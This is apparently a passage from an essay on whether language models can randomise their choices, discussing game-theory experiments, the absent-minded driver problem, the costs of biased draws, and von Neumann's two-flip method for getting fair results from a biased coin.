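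Jang and colleagues deliberately use the same effect in simulated opinion surveys. Their method randomly varies the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the persona description, giving 36 possible combinations. It reduced the average distance between simulated and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. The extra variety depends on a program that picks the prompt at random, so a model can't use this method to randomise on its own.

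Access to the tool improved play only when the models used it. Haiku called it in 2,139 of 2,160 game decisions and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 called it in 98% of decisions at k = 2, but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where it kept playing Top almost every time. Foster estimates that an opponent who learned how Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini or Nemotron tends to play could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff, even when those models had the tool. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

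*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In its game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one unused horse in every round. Picking among the remaining horses at random is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, the software offered the model a randomly picked horse, which the model could race or ignore.

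The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the offer. The three stronger ones followed it more often when the prompt said random play was an equilibrium, but less often against weak opponents. That is sensible, because random play protects against a clever opponent but doesn't exploit a predictable one. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments under each prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

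### Is the distribution already the strategy?

These results can also be described as a strategy carried out correctly. In game theory, a behavioural strategy is a rule that gives every action a probability in each situation the player can recognise. A next-token distribution closely fits this definition, with the prompt as the situation and the sampler making a fresh draw each time. On this view, a model that gives A 97% is playing a strategy of 97% A, the software carries it out perfectly, and there is no separate intention that the sampling fails to follow.

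This view is right about payoffs, because the driver's chance of getting home, or an opponent's chance of winning, depends on how often the model chooses each action, not on what it meant to do. If the model reasons before choosing, its strategy is how often it chooses each action averaged over all the reasoning it might produce.

When a prompt asks a model to choose an option two-thirds of the time, the model's choices should be judged against that frequency, whether or not the model has intentions. Models also write down targets that they don't follow. Foster read a sample of 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

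The tool provides better evidence because it changes what a model can do without changing the prizes. At k = 8, Haiku played Top 95% of the time without the tool and 55% with it. If Haiku had preferred to play Top 95% of the time, an optional tool should have made little difference. This isn't conclusive, because the paragraph describing the tool may have prompted Haiku to randomise. Gemma 4 played Top about 99% of the time either way, which is consistent with that being its strategy.

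A model can also have a sensible reason for not mixing. In equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average. All ten sampled Haiku replies that chose Left as Column broke this tie by picking the action with the higher joint earnings. That is reasonable for one player in one round, but a model that always breaks the tie the same way is predictable.

The absent-minded driver can fall into the same trap. A driver who continues with probability two-thirds always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any given exit the chance that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose the driver sticks to two-thirds at the other exit. At the first exit, leaving earns 0, and continuing earns 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. At the second, leaving earns 4 and continuing earns 1. The average advantage of continuing is therefore

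$$\tfrac{3}{5}\times 2 - \tfrac{2}{5}\times 3 = 0$$

A driver who concludes that it makes no difference and so continues will reason the same way at the next exit and end up at the motel, with a payoff of 1.

This calculation follows *The Absent-Minded Driver*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, which argues that planning a trip and acting at an exit involve different considerations but don't conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein thought they did conflict. They let the driver at an exit choose a new probability of continuing, for that exit and any still to come, while keeping the 3/5 belief. The best probability is then 1/3, not the planned 2/3. Under their analysis, the only probability a driver would have no reason to revise is 4/9, which earns 1.19 on average instead of 1.33. The online explainer *absent minded driver dilemma* works through both analyses.

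### What a biased draw costs

The driver's expected payoff is 4p − 3p², where p is the probability of continuing. Subtracting this from the best possible payoff of 4/3 gives the loss:

$$\tfrac{4}{3} - (4p - 3p^2) = 3\left(p - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

In matching pennies for stakes of 1, an opponent who knows that a player shows heads with probability p can always make the choice that beats the more likely side. If p is above one half, the opponent wins a fraction p of the rounds and loses the rest, gaining 2p − 1 per round on average. For any p, the average gain is |2p − 1|.

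| Probability p | Driver's payoff | Driver's loss | Opponent's gain in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 67% | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 1.31 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 1.23 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The driver loses little from small errors because the loss grows with the square of the error. Missing the best probability by five percentage points lowers the expected payoff by 0.0075. In matching pennies, a well-informed opponent can use the same error to gain an average of 0.10 per round. A driver who continues 85% of the time does slightly worse than one who tosses a fair coin, but better than one who continues with probability 4/9.

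In the task with stated probabilities, five of the six models Foster tested always chose A at a target of two-thirds. A driver who did the same would lose 0.33. With the tool, the largest error at that target was 3.3 percentage points, and a driver with that error would lose 0.003. These losses are hypothetical because Foster didn't give the models the driver's problem.

The opponent's gain depends on knowing the bias, but an 85% bias is easy to discover. An opponent who watches nine independent choices and assumes that the more common option is the favoured one will be right more than 99% of the time. The same model may also be playing many other people, who can share what they learn.

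Averaging over different prompts can hide much of what an opponent could gain from a model's bias. At even odds and without the tool, Gemini chose the named letter in 51% of decisions overall, so an opponent could gain only 0.02. But it chose that letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% when the prompt listed it second, so an opponent who knew the order could gain about 0.32.

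### Aiming at a different probability

If a model's bias is known, a user could compensate by requesting a different probability from the one they want. Suppose a model squares the requested odds, so that a request for 60% A, or odds of 1.5 to 1, produces odds of 2.25 to 1. To get A two-thirds of the time, or odds of 2 to 1, the user would request odds of about 1.41 to 1, which is 58.6%.

Adjusting the requested probability to correct a model's bias works only if its choices change gradually with the request. In *Failure to Mix*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time when asked for 50% and never when asked for 49%. If the share of "sun" rose steadily between those points, a user who wanted two-thirds would have to request about 49.7%, and changing the request by a tenth of a point would move the result by about ten points. The share could also jump suddenly, in which case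 no request would produce two-thirds.

In Foster's experiment, the models that reasoned without a tool almost always chose the likelier letter when the target was uneven, so only the 50% target produced useful variation. At that target, Haiku chose the named letter 63% of the time, Gemma 4 70%, Qwen3.8 77% and Luna 84%. On these averages, a driver could ask Haiku for an even choice and continue almost exactly as often as necessary.

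That may not work on a single prompt, however, because the 63% is an average over twelve versions. If Haiku always chose the named letter in some versions and never in others, a driver using any one version would get either 1 or 0. Qwen3.8's immediate answers give some idea of the variation. At even odds, it chose the named letter in 67% of decisions overall, 77% when the prompt listed that letter first and 56% when the prompt listed it second. If either of the last two rates held for every choice of letters, the driver would lose less than 0.04 in expected payoff, far less than by always continuing.

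Someone also has to measure the bias before correcting it. Estimating a probability near two-thirds to within five points takes about 340 draws, and the estimate applies only to that model, prompt and setting. A model can't easily make the correction itself. Telling GPT-4o its past frequencies did little to improve its choices, and the models Foster tested alternated or filled quotas when shown a record of their own choices.

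### Two draws for one fair result

Another remedy doesn't require knowing the bias. John von Neumann described it in his 1951 paper *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*. As NIST's *unbiased coin flipping algorithm* explains, the procedure flips the coin twice and returns 1 for heads then tails, or 0 for tails then heads. If both flips are the same, it discards them and flips twice more.

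When the coin lands heads with probability p, heads then tails has a probability of p(1 − p), and tails then heads has a probability of (1 − p)p. These are equal whatever p is, so the result is exactly fair. A pair is usable with probability 2p(1 − p), which makes the expected number of pairs

$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$$

| Probability of the likelier side | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
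| 85% | 3.9 |
| 97% | 17 |
| 99% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 501 |

For GPT-4o, which answered heads in 85% of the coin flips that Jang and colleagues requested, the method would take about four pairs of flips on average, or eight separate calls. A small change to the method gives a probability of two-thirds directly. The driver flips three times and starts again unless one flip differs from the other two. The odd one out is equally likely to be first, second or third, so the driver can continue if it is first or second and exit if it is third. This takes 1/(p(1 − p)) flips on average, which is again about eight when p is 85%.

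If the bias is known, a simpler method comes close to the optimal payoff. A driver who makes two separate flips with an 85% chance of heads, and continues only if both land heads, continues 72% of the time. This lowers the expected payoff by less than 0.01 from the optimum.

Near-certainty makes von Neumann's method useless in practice. When asked to choose A 70% of the time, GPT-4o favoured A by 2.5 million to one, so the method would need about 1.25 million pairs of answers on average to produce one result. If a model always gives the same answer, the procedure never ends. *Fair gambling with a biased coin* explains that no other method could work in that case either, because a coin that always lands the same way can produce only one sequence of flips, and one sequence can't lead to two different results. Asking for an even choice is therefore better, since models are usually least certain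 there, but it may also fail. In the game with k = 2, Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action every time.

The two flips must also be independent and have the same bias, as *make a fair coin from a biased coin* points out. Two choices in one reply don't meet this condition. In *Failure to Mix*, the second choice tended to offset the first, so at a requested 49% nearly every usable pair would be "0" then "1", and the procedure would give the same result almost every time.

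Suppose a model chooses A first with probability 85%, then switches to the other option 90% of the time, whichever it chose first. It produces A then B with probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%, and B then A with probability 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5%. The method discards the 10% of pairs in which both choices are the same. Of the remaining pairs, 85% are A then B, so the original bias is unchanged.

Changing the prompt between draws can be just as harmful. If A has a probability of 90% under one listing order and 20% under the other, and each pair takes its first draw from the first order and its second draw from the other, the pair will be A then B 72% of the time and B then A only 2% of the time. Small differences matter less. If the probability of A falls from 85% to 84% between the two draws, about 52% of the pairs containing one A and one B will be A then B, and 48% will be B then A.

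*Make a fair coin from a biased coin* mentions later methods by Elias and Peres that waste fewer flips but depend on the same assumptions.

Separate calls should meet both conditions if they use the same prompt, fresh random numbers and no record of earlier answers, and if the provider doesn't change the model or its settings in between. The remedy can therefore work for a model that still gives both answers reasonably often. But a model can't restart from the original prompt within a single reply, so an outside program has to make the calls, compare the answers and discard the equal pairs. That program could usually generate a random number itself, with far less computation than eight calls to a language model.
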